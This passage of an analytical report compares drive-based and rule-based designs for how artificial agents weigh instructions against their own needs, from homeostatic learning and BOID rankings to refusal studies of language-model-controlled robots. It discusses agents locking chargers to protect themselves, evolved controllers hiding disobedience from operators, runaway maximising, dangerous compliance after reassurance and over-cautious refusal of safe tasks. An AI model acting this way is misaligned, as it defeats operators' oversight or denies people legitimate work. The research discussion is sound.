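| Only the emotion system learns | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.21% |
| Only the cognitive system learns | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.83% |
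| Neither learns | −0.33 | 0.25 | 1.20% |

The full system had the highest well-being and energy. Its advantage in collisions is less certain because the margins of error overlap. The cognitive system did poorly alone because its rules covered only some situations and extended only one decision ahead. A third version divided the work more clearly. Its emotion system learned how good each state is, and its cognitive system learned what changes it. This version was simpler and did about as well.

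The timing of decisions mattered even more than learning. ALEC reconsiders its behaviour only when a bodily variable changes state or a cue predicts such a change. When Gadanho replaced these triggers with fixed intervals, average energy fell to 0.09, although both systems could still learn. The version that learned nothing but still switched behaviour in response to events averaged 0.25. This is some of the best evidence for Simon's claim that an agent needs a way to interrupt what it is doing, at least in a task where useful opportunities are brief.

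In experiments with the emotion system alone, the robot learned to meet the needs included in its reward and neglected whichever one was left out. Without energy in the reward, it kept moving and rarely hit anything, but its average energy was 0.03. Without activity, it moved only as a last resort.

ALEC had no operator to give it orders. Gadanho notes that a designer could give ALEC prior knowledge either as preferences in the emotion system or as rules in the cognitive system. An instruction added as a rule would get the same bonus of 1.0 as any other rule, so a strong learned aversion could outweigh it. ALEC might also delete the rule if following it did not improve the robot's bodily state.

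### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Gadanho chose the terms and weights of ALEC's reward by hand. Keramati and Gutkin's theory of animal behaviour has a simpler rule, in which an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the animal's overall drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define this drive as the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state, or set point. For needs with set points *h*ᵢ* and current values *h*ᵢ,

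drive *D* = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

reward = *D* before the outcome − *D* after it

The constants *m* and *n* control how strongly large deviations count. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the courier robot has two needs, each measured on a 100-point scale. Its charge is 40 points below its set point, and its motor temperature is 30 points above its set point.

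drive = √(40² + 30²) = 50

The courier can either gain 10 points of charge or cool its motor by 10 points:

reward for charging = 50 − √(30² + 30²) = 7.6

reward for cooling = 50 − √(40² + 20²) = 5.3

Charging is worth more because charge is further from its set point. If the motor had been at the right temperature, 10 points of charge would have given a reward of 10. An unmet need therefore makes satisfying a different one less rewarding, which Keramati and Gutkin compare to the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. Going past a set point gives a negative reward. If the charge is already at its set point and the motor is 30 points too hot, another 10 points of charge increases the drive from 30 to 31.6, for a reward of −1.6.

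To match other features of animal behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin require *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of its deviation. Gaining 10 points earns the courier 700 when it is 40 short but 300 when it is 20 short, just as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. The agent also becomes cautious. When it is 20 points short, a certain gain of 10 earns 300, while an even chance of gaining 20 or nothing earns 200 on average.

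### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

An agent that maximises reward and one that keeps its needs near their set points might seem to have different aims. Keramati and Gutkin proved that they behave the same way if reward is drive reduction and the agent discounts future rewards, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. The proof is easiest to follow in separate time steps. If each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by *γ*, where *γ* is less than 1, the total discounted reward is

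Σₜ *γ*ᵗ(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × (*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the expression in the last brackets, the discounted sum of all future deviations. A policy that earns the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set points, with deviations in the near future counting most.

The result does not hold without discounting. Suppose the courier starts with a drive of 10. It can recharge at once, which reduces its drive to 0 and keeps it there, or it can let its drive rise to 50, stay there for a step, and then recharge fully. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive, so both courses earn 10. With *γ* = 0.9, recharging at once still earns 10, but the dangerous course earns −40 + 0 + 0.81 × 50 = 0.5.

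The theory also explains why an agent might act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats that repeatedly receive a signal before an alcohol injection learn to warm themselves when they notice the signal. The simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced the total deviation from its target temperature. A courier robot trained this way could learn to charge before a long trip instead of waiting for a low-battery alarm. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applied the same approach to eating habits.

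Besides discounting, the theory depends on several assumptions:

- **Effects add up.** Each outcome moves the body by a certain amount, and the model adds this to the current state.
- **Estimates are right on average.** An animal judges food by taste before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that saccharin is attractive because its taste misleads this estimate. A courier whose sensor overstated how much charge it was getting could likewise learn to prefer a useless charger.
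- **The set points are suitable.** The theory does not explain where they come from, although Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution could have tuned them.

The proof also applies to the best possible policy, which a learning agent may not find in time. In one simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million steps. But it could move only one unit at a time, so it learned that a direction was bad before going far. A robot next to a staircase may fall the first time it moves the wrong way, before it has learned to avoid the stairs.

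In this theory, as in Psi, an instruction has to become a need before it can influence the agent. An operator could give the courier a need for delivered parcels, with a set point of one. The first delivery would be rewarding, and a second would be slightly punishing. The courier's other needs would still affect whether it made the first delivery.

### The argument for bounded objectives

Some AI safety researchers regard the lack of reward for a second parcel as an important advantage. A machine rewarded for every additional paper clip has a reason to keep making them, however much this harms everything else. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, draw an alternative from biology, where too much food or heat harms an animal just as too little does. An agent with homeostatic objectives would have less to gain from extreme behaviour,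 because each objective has a point beyond which more is worse.

An agent with several such objectives has a further reason for moderation, since it could work on another objective instead of overshooting one target. Some objectives, such as money, have no natural upper limit, and Pihlakas and colleagues recommend diminishing returns for these. Suppose an agent can divide 10 units between two such objectives. If its score is the total number of units, putting all 10 into one objective scores the same as an even split. If its score is the sum of the square roots of the units in each objective, the even split scores about 4.5 and putting all 10 into one scores about 3.2.

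This argument is convincing about the objective, but less convincing about what an agent might do to protect it. A homeostatic courier with a full battery might still benefit from a spare charger, a backup for that charger, and a lock that stops anyone from unplugging them. Each precaution makes a future deviation slightly less likely, and Keramati and Gutkin's learner minimises future deviations. Discounting and the effort of taking precautions would limit this behaviour, but the set point alone would not. A bounded objective therefore weakens the case for Omohundro's instrumental self-preservation but does not remove it.

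### Testing language models on homeostatic tasks

Roland Pihlakas has developed tests of whether AI systems handle objectives like these correctly. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) introduced a set of small grid worlds in which agents can fail by overshooting a target, neglecting one objective for another, ignoring a safety constraint or using up a shared resource.

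A second set of tests removes the grid and gives a language model only short text descriptions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times on each of four tasks, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current numbers and its latest reward, and replied with the amounts to consume.

Both models could usually keep one variable near its target, but they struggled with two, even though the variables were independent and the rewards fell when the model overshot. In one run, GPT-4o mini had already let the second variable rise about 300 above its target. It should then have added nothing, but it added 15, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the variable was almost 11,000 above its target. A one-line program that added only the shortfall, if any, would have avoided this.

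In another task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put everything into the first objective and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance helped a lot but did not always prevent this. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began with an even split but was putting all 10 units into the second objective by step six.

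In the last task, the models harvested food that grows back. One took too little, and the other took too much but did not exhaust the supply.

The failures usually followed a period of sensible behaviour, and the models rarely recovered. Their context windows still had plenty of room, so running out of space was not the cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, or fall back on a habit of maximising learned in training. They also suggest that repetition may push the models' internal activity into an unusual state, which they compare to stress or boredom. A later version of *BioBlue* proposes that the models copy their recent answers, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one objective. The experiments do not show which of these causes is responsible.

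It is hard to tell how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to illustrate types of failure, so they give no overall scores, and some runs went well to the end. The two models they tested were also small and date from 2024. *EcoGym* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated economies. In its freelancing game, a leading agent repeatedly inspected tasks, submitted work and restored its energy. This suggests that newer models can balance a need against a task over a long run. But restoring energy also helped the agent earn money, so the game is a weaker test of whether an agent stops when it has enough.

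The language models in these tests had set points only as instructions in a prompt, whereas ALEC's were part of the program that computed its reward. The results therefore show that telling a model to act homeostatically is not a reliable substitute for a mechanism that enforces the limits, but not that homeostatic drives themselves fail to prevent runaway behaviour.

### The artificial id

ALEC and Keramati and Gutkin's agents receive a reward at each step. The controller in Yakov Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id* (2026) receives no such reward and improves only because successful versions last longer. At present, developers write most of the rules for when an AI agent should start, retry or stop. *Artificial Id* proposes an "id" that would decide whether an agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing, and an "ego", such as a language model, that would work out how to do it. Both terms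 are borrowed from Freud.

The experiment tests only a very simple id. A simulated body moves in a virtual Petri dish containing two sources, one of which has food. Weak guidance pushes the body towards an estimate of the food's location. A controller with at most 20 adjustable numbers adds its own push and can use signals about the direction and strength of nearby sources.

Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it runs out, the program picks one of the surviving controllers at random, copies it with small mutations, and puts the copy in charge of the same body. A controller that spends 85% of its time near food lasts about five times as long as one that never gets there, so it has more chances to be copied. The controller does not receive a reward or a description of its task, and cannot observe its remaining lifetime. Shkolnikov acknowledges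 that the process is still optimisation, because survival acts as a measure of fitness for the population.

Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages at a time and repeated each condition three times. The main measure was occupancy, the share of time spent close enough to the food to slow the clock.

In the first world, the guidance was accurate enough to bring the body close to the food. The controllers learned to push backwards almost constantly, rather than to steer with their sensors as Shkolnikov had expected. The push kept the body too slow for its heading to change and, combined with the guidance, held it just inside the feeding zone. A controller with no sensors that applied a constant push achieved the same improvement. A hand-built controller that steered with its sensors did better than the easy solution evolution had found.

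In the second world, the food could move while the guidance still pointed to its old location, so the earlier strategy became unreliable and the controllers learned to use the local food signal. In the third, Shkolnikov let them learn this and then either swapped the signal's left and right or moved the food to the other source. Only some populations could continue to evolve.

| Test | Occupancy in the three runs | Comparison |
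|---|---|---|
| Outdated guidance | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 | 0.034 at the start, 0.405 for the best constant push, 0.674 for the hand-built controller |
| Left and right swapped | Above 0.405 in all three | Below 0.01 for frozen populations |
| Food moved to the other source | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 | 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for frozen populations |

These results show that a very small controller can acquire useful behaviour, and replace it when it stops working, without receiving a reward. Recovery depended on how the controllers mutated. When Shkolnikov fixed the size of the mutations instead of letting it evolve, one version stayed near zero after the swap and another reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only three independent runs. The population adapted rather than any single controller, so the experiment does not show an individual agent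 learning to preserve itself.

Shkolnikov did not test the proposed combination with a language model. The experiment included no planner, tools or user instructions, so it doesn't show what would happen if the id favoured one action and an operator ordered another. In the proposed design, the id could influence what the agent attempts, but a separate system would check each action against the permissions the user had granted. The id could not expand those permissions or trade away fixed safety constraints. Unlike the bonus for rules in ALEC, this check could block a forbidden action however strongly the drive favoured it.

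A permission check can block an agent's actions, but it can't make the agent carry out an order its id has no tendency to pursue. The designer would have to arrange the id's environment so that useful work helped the id persist. The first world shows how this could go wrong. If operators shut down agents that appeared to disobey, for example, the surviving ids might be those that obeyed, or those whose disobedience was harder to notice.

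## BOID and robots that can refuse a command

In Psi and Clarion, an order affects the agent only by adding to a need, a drive or a score, so a strong enough drive can outweigh it. Other designs store orders separately from the agent's desires and set in advance which takes priority. BOID, a 2001 design for software agents, does this with an explicit ranking. Later robots use similar rules to decide whether to accept a spoken command.

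### Adding obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions

BOID extends the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, which researchers have used to design software agents since the early 1990s. Beliefs represent how the world is, desires represent what the agent would like, and intentions represent what it has committed to doing. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. A courier robot that has decided to take the bridge keeps to that decision unless something important changes, instead of comparing every route again at each corner. This saves computation and makes its behaviour steadier. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that current talk of "agentic AI" overlooks decades of research on agents of this kind.

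BDI doesn't represent orders separately from beliefs, desires and intentions. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) therefore adds obligations, which cover norms, commitments to others and, for the courier, instructions from its operator. Like desires, obligations motivate the agent, but they come from outside it. Ordinary programs rarely represent norms explicitly, because their programmers write them to behave correctly. Broersen and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent needs some way to reason about its obligations because it can violate them, for instance when two conflict.

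### How the rules work

Each of BOID's four components is a set of rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". An obligation rule might be "if there is a parcel, deliver it", and a desire rule might be "if the battery is low, recharge". The agent starts with its observations, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions one at a time. A rule can apply if its condition is already in the set of conclusions and the opposite of its result is not. Once the agent has accepted "go to the charger" and believes this means not delivering the parcel now, the delivery rule can no longer apply.

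The outcome therefore depends on which rule the agent applies first. Every rule has a number, and the agent applies the applicable rule with the lowest number. In the basic design, all the rules in one component have lower numbers than all the rules in the next, so the designer in effect ranks the components. Whenever the agent applies an intention, obligation or desire, it goes back to its beliefs to work out the consequences before it adds anything else.

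Broersen and colleagues list 15 types of conflict. Four occur within a single component, as when an obligation to be honest clashes with an obligation to be polite. The other 11 involve two or more components, for example when someone wants a nap but intends to catch a plane.

Four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six rankings that put beliefs first, which they call *realistic*. An agent that ranked desires above beliefs could plan a long holiday while believing it had no time off. The order of the letters in an agent's name gives its ranking, so a BIOD agent ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. Agents that rank obligations above desires are *social*, and those that do the opposite are *selfish*. Agents that rank intentions directly after beliefs are *simple-minded*, or stable.

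### One trip under two rankings

In one of Broersen and colleagues' examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip. It wants a good hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent can stay within its budget only by taking a cheap hotel. A social BIOD agent and a selfish BIDO agent reach different conclusions:

| Step | BIOD (social) | BIDO (selfish) |
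|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Third component | Obligation: do not overspend | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| Return to beliefs | The hotel must be cheap | The trip will cost too much |
| Last component | The desire for a good hotel is blocked | The obligation not to overspend is blocked |

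The belief that the trip will cost too much is an addition to the published rules. Without it, nothing would contradict the obligation not to overspend, so the selfish agent would accept both that obligation and the good hotel.

A social agent does not always follow a new command. Suppose the courier intends to finish its current delivery, wants to recharge, and receives a command to return to the depot at once. It can do only one of these. A BOID or BODI courier returns to the depot, and a BDIO or BDOI courier recharges. A BIOD courier is also social, but it finishes the delivery because its earlier intention ranks above the new obligation. An operator who wants to be able to redirect the courier would need to rank obligations above both intentions and desires.

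Unlike drives, desires in BOID have no strength. Thirst in Psi can eventually outweigh a ban on drinking, but in a social BOID agent the ban takes priority however long the agent has gone without water. This protects instructions much better, but it also lets a trivial order override a serious need.

Ranking the components does not settle conflicts within one of them, such as two orders from different people. Broersen and colleagues discuss a man called Al who has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob, because failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable even if the task is trivial. Comparing only the two tasks would leave out this consequence, so a fuller version of BOID works out several complete sets of conclusions and then chooses one. It could, for example, choose at random or prefer the set that satisfies the most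 desires. Broersen and colleagues say that all the methods they list have drawbacks, and they leave the choice of method for later research. They wrote a prototype that runs small examples like the conference trip, but they did not test BOID on a robot.

### The robot at the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a system that lets a robot reject spoken commands and explain why. They argue that a robot should accept a command to do X only if it meets five conditions:

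1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do X.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do X.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** it is able to do X right now.
4. **Social role and obligation:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do X.
5. **Normative permissibility:** doing X does not violate any norm.

Their program handles the last two conditions with a logical rule. The robot adopts X as a goal if it has an obligation to do X and no permission to leave X undone. The obligation depends on who is speaking, since a supervisor can give ordinary orders but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. A safety rule gives the robot permission to leave X undone whenever X might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

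In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands on a table. It sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. The person then tells it to walk forward, and the robot accepts this as a goal because nothing in its beliefs suggests that walking is dangerous. But before moving, it checks its sonar and finds no surface ahead. The goal fails, and the robot replies that it cannot walk forward because there is no support.

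The person repeats the command. This time the robot already believes there is no support ahead, so it infers that walking might harm it and does not adopt the goal. It answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person says, "I will catch you", and gives the command a third time. The robot agrees and walks forward. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the harm rule to allow exceptions, and the promise to catch the robot evidently acts as one.

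The robot decides whether to refuse by applying a rule about harm to a sonar reading, and the promise changes what it infers from them. The refusal does not depend on affect, because the program has no variable for fear that rises near the edge and no drive that competes with obedience. Any possible harm is enough to make an action unsafe, so the rule does not distinguish a large danger from a small one.

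IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this reverses two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put obeying people above a robot's survival. But one sentence from the person was enough to undo the reversal and make the robot obey. The published rules don't require the robot to check whether the person is close enough to catch it or intends to.

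Briggs and Scheutz also showed the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from someone without the right authority. These demonstrations were proofs of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz had written some of the robot's explanations by hand. They planned to test the system on many more commands and with people who had not helped to build it.

### Guilt that disables weapons

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam of the Georgia Institute of Technology used an emotion-like variable to help restrict a robot's behaviour. They introduced their "ethical adaptor" in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it in more detail. The US Army funded the work, which concerns robots that can use lethal force.

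The adaptor works alongside an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack before the robot carries it out. The governor allows an attack only if no rule prohibits it and the mission's rules of engagement require it. It then looks for the weapon and aim that should do the least damage to civilians. In one simulation, a drone's controller proposed attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a rule protected cultural landmarks, including the cemetery.

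The governor relies on predictions, which can be wrong. After an attack, the adaptor compares the damage with what the robot expected and raises a variable called guilt if the damage was much worse. Criticism from an operator can raise it too. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot does not experience guilt, but the variable still counts as affect in the broad sense. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains that guilt can lead people to change their behaviour constructively and hopes to add compassion and empathy to robots that care for children or older people.

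The amount of guilt added after an attack is

guilt = *a* × (Σₖ *σ*ₖ*β*ₖ + *τ* − *θ*)

Here *β*ₖ is the amount of each kind of damage and *σ*ₖ is its weight. Operator criticism contributes *τ*, and *θ* is a threshold set for each robot. The scaling factor *a* falls as the mission becomes more important.

During a mission, the robot's guilt can rise but not fall, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As guilt rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At maximum guilt it loses all of them, though it can still do reconnaissance.

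Arkin and colleagues simulated an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun, and set the maximum guilt at 100. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians. The attack killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The adaptor gave each death a weight of 1, the unexpected casualties a weight of 50 and the unexpected damage to the building a weight of 25. With *a* set at 0.75 and no contribution from *τ* or *θ*,

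guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This disabled the bombs. The helicopter attacked a second target with missiles and again killed more civilians than predicted. Guilt reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled the remaining weapons.

The two deaths contributed only 1.5 points to the first total. Almost all the rest came from the damage exceeding what the mission allowed, so the same deaths would have produced very little guilt if the mission's limits had permitted them. A higher mission priority also reduces guilt. The same attack would have added 77 points in a low-priority mission and 38.5 in a high-priority one, so a commander who called every mission high-priority would weaken the restriction.

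Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism worked. They did not measure whether it would reduce civilian deaths, and it restricts the robot only after something has gone wrong. It would also work the same way if the variable were not called guilt. Still, the design limits how an emotion-like state can change the robot's response to an instruction. In EMA, coping can make an agent abandon a goal or discount a prohibition. Guilt in the adaptor can only add restrictions, so it can stop the robot from following an order to attack but cannot make it attack when the governor forbids it.

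People can still overrule the robot. According to Communications of the ACM, another part of Arkin's architecture explains why the robot is refusing to attack, and two people must then approve the use of the weapon.

### Is a fixed order too brittle?

A fixed ranking can give the wrong answer in a situation its designer did not expect. If a social courier has an order to stay on the road and a desire to avoid damage, it will stay on the road even when a lorry is coming towards it. The designer could add an exception for lorries, but would also have to anticipate falling trees and floods.

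In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that robots need a flexible safety hierarchy instead. In a medical emergency, the user's safety may matter most. In a collapsed building, it may be more important to keep a rescue robot working, because no other machine can reach the survivors. They also criticise Briggs and Scheutz's process for not considering whether a new request might disrupt the robot's schedule, although the third condition seems a natural place for this.

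Someone also has to choose the ranking, and the people affected may disagree. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot taxi whose passenger tells it to drive off-road, which is safe for the passenger but will damage the car. They ask "whose machine is this to damage?" Their answer is to decide separately which refusals a user can override:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
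|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, a user would have to show their authority to do so and accept liability for the result. By this standard, the Nao dropped its refusal too easily. The danger was to the machine, there was no emergency, and the person did not accept liability for a fall. Allowing users to override refusals of illegal tasks is also questionable, since accepting liability does little for a victim who never agreed to the risk.

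The best reply to the objection is that people can inspect a fixed ranking. Before using a BOID agent, an operator can check its ranking to see whether an instruction will take priority over a desire. If the agent disobeys, a developer can find the rule that blocked the instruction. A flexible hierarchy makes this harder, because the result also depends on how the robot judges the context. Whoever designs or trains that judgement is still choosing priorities. A flexible hierarchy may also give users a new way to get round a refusal, by persuading the robot that there is an emergency.

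This reply is most convincing for a small number of severe dangers, where an unnecessary refusal does much less harm than a mistaken action. A fixed order is less suitable for everyday decisions, such as whether a late parcel justifies a detour. Designers can let a robot learn most of its behaviour and use a fixed rule to remove the most dangerous options. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) tested this in *When Robots Say No*, using a simulated robot that could obey, refuse, ask a question or suggest something safer. Blocking the option to obey when the risk was high eliminated unsafe obedience and reduced trust less than penalising violations during training did. Trust was also simulated, using a model based on people's ratings of written scenarios.

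A person inspecting the order also cannot tell whether the robot will recognise when a rule applies. The Nao refused because it had a sensor for missing floors and a rule about them. It would have walked into a puddle if told to, unless someone had added a rule for that as well.

### Refusal in robots controlled by language models

Language models can recognise many more hazards than a hand-written list covers, but when they control a robot, they often carry out dangerous commands, even ones they would refuse in a chat.

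*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven models on five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup. The models refused 73% of requests in text but 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the method of control. On a real robot, six models that controlled the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

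Sun and colleagues found several reasons for this. Sometimes the model misidentified an object, or named it correctly but didn't work out the danger. Models agreed to put the can on the burner in 174 runs, and in those runs they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. In other runs the model understood what it was doing and went ahead. Ranking safety above obedience would not have helped with the can, because the models never identified a danger.

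It might have helped more in the experiments in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which gave six models ordinary instructions that were dangerous because of something in the scene. In one task, a person asks the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for chemicals. The models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes when they only had to say what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of all the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then mixed them anyway and reported, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

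The whole increase came from the three models with publicly available weights. Unsafe actions by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues found that every model they tested refused less often when it controlled a robot, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two studies used different tasks and ways of controlling the robot, and neither establishes why their results differ. Both are small, with five tasks in one and 11 in the other.

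Alt's experiment also included a version of "I will catch you". When a model refused, a scripted operator replied up to three times, first with a reassurance such as "the fridge is fine". Models that had refused then complied in 10% of chat episodes and 22% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step, mostly after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control episodes, but complied in another 54 after the operator replied. The promise to catch the Nao at least addressed the danger of falling, whereas the reassurance about the fridge did not show that the operator knew what was in the tube.

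Two OpenAI models never gave way to pressure from the operator in 1,131 episodes. But they were also too cautious, declining or asking a question in 84% of the robot-control episodes where the scene offered a safe way to do the job. Alt describes this as closer to "a fixed priority on caution" than to careful reasoning about the scene, and sees the opposite priority, on following instructions, in the models with public weights. These models therefore seem to have some of the rigidity of a fixed order without its main advantage, which is that people can look up the ranking in advance.

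Developers could try to teach a model an explicit ranking. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to work out, before it responds, who gave each instruction and which takes precedence. In one example, the developer's instructions contain Asimov's laws and outrank a user's request to silence all fire alarms at night, so the model should refuse. An operator could change the priorities by editing the text, much as a designer can reorder BOID's components. But the model still has to apply the ranking correctly, and Alt's results show that good behaviour in text may not carry over to a robot.

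Newer tests include more of the conflicts that BOID was meant to handle. *CATWAY* (2026) gives each simulated workplace ten numbered safety rules and specifies how much authority each kind of person has. *LUDIUS* (2026) includes requests from two people that cannot both be met, such as when both want the only pair of scissors. The robot passes if it refuses or proposes a compromise or an order for taking turns, and fails if it simply carries out one person's request.

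Alt recommends rules for who may override a refusal and what an operator must say to do so, such as naming the specific hazard. A separate monitor, much like Arkin's governor, could also check each action against the laboratory's records before the robot carries it out. If the records correctly identified both bottles, the monitor could stop a model from pouring bleach into acid even if the model had decided to follow the instruction.

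## LeCun's cost module and Byrnes's steering subsystem: fixed drives for advanced AI

Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes have considered building a safeguard into a highly capable agent, whereas a monitor like the one Alt recommends checks an agent's actions from outside. The safeguard would be a small set of fixed drives beneath a planner that learns nearly everything else. LeCun thinks such drives would make the agent controllable. Byrnes thinks they might, but he also thinks nobody yet knows which drives to build.

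### How LeCun's agent plans

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was working at Meta when he published his design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he combined mostly existing ideas and thought that getting them to work together would probably take many years.

The agent's *world model* is a neural network that predicts how the world will change if the agent acts in a certain way. Its *actor* proposes actions, and its *cost module* gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". The courier robot would choose a route like this:

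1. The perception module estimates the current state, such as the robot's position and charge.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it finds a good plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks at the result and plans again.

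Engineers have used versions of this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's main change is that the agent learns its world model, and part of its cost, from experience. The world model also leaves out unpredictable details. The courier's model might predict whether a road will be clear but not how every leaf beside it will move.

Planning like this is slow, and the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore lets it train a faster network to imitate its plans. Once the courier has practised a route, this network can choose actions directly from what the robot perceives, without using the world model or the cost to compare alternatives. This weakens any safeguard in the cost module. If the courier practised on an empty street and children are now playing there, it might drive on without calculating the danger.

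### The intrinsic cost and the critic

The cost module has a learned part and a fixed part, the *intrinsic cost*, which contains the agent's basic drives. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for low energy reserves, dangerous heat and excessive force, which resemble hunger and pain. He also suggests social terms that make people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant to the agent. LeCun rules out changing the intrinsic cost through learning or outside modification, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

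The learned part, the *critic*, predicts future intrinsic cost. Without it, the planner would have to simulate every plan far into the future. The agent stores each state it encounters in memory, along with the time and the intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state and a cost recorded later, then adjusts the critic so that its prediction is closer to that cost. If the courier often runs flat two hours after leaving the depot half-charged, the critic learns to predict a high cost for leaving half-charged, although nothing is wrong yet.

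LeCun compares pain and hunger to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. He concludes that such agents will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". In this report's terms, both the intrinsic cost and the critic produce affect.

### The weights decide between drives

Both parts of the cost are weighted sums. For a state *s*,

*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ · *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · *TC*ⱼ(*s*)

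Each *IC*ᵢ is one intrinsic drive, and each *TC*ⱼ is one term of the trainable critic. Another module, the *configurator*, sets the weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ and prepares the rest of the agent for its current task.

Suppose the courier can deliver a parcel by driving through a crowded market or by taking the ring road. The costs below are invented:

| Route | Low battery | Danger to people | Late delivery |
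|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Ring road | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Low battery and danger to people are intrinsic costs, with weights of 1 and 3. Late delivery is a critic term with a weight of 1.

market = 0.4 + 3 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 1.40

ring road = 0.6 + 3 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.25

The courier takes the ring road. If the configurator now doubles the weight on late delivery, the total cost is 1.50 for the market route and 1.75 for the ring road, so the courier drives through the crowd. Neither the drive that protects people nor its weight has changed, but the larger penalty for lateness now outweighs it.

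The configurator therefore settles these conflicts. LeCun recognised part of the problem when he warned that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. He preferred to give the configurator more freedom over the critic. But in this example the configurator changed only a critic term, so a designer would also have to limit how large the weights on such terms can become. The configurator is also the module LeCun specified least. He calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

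### Instructions and guardrails as costs

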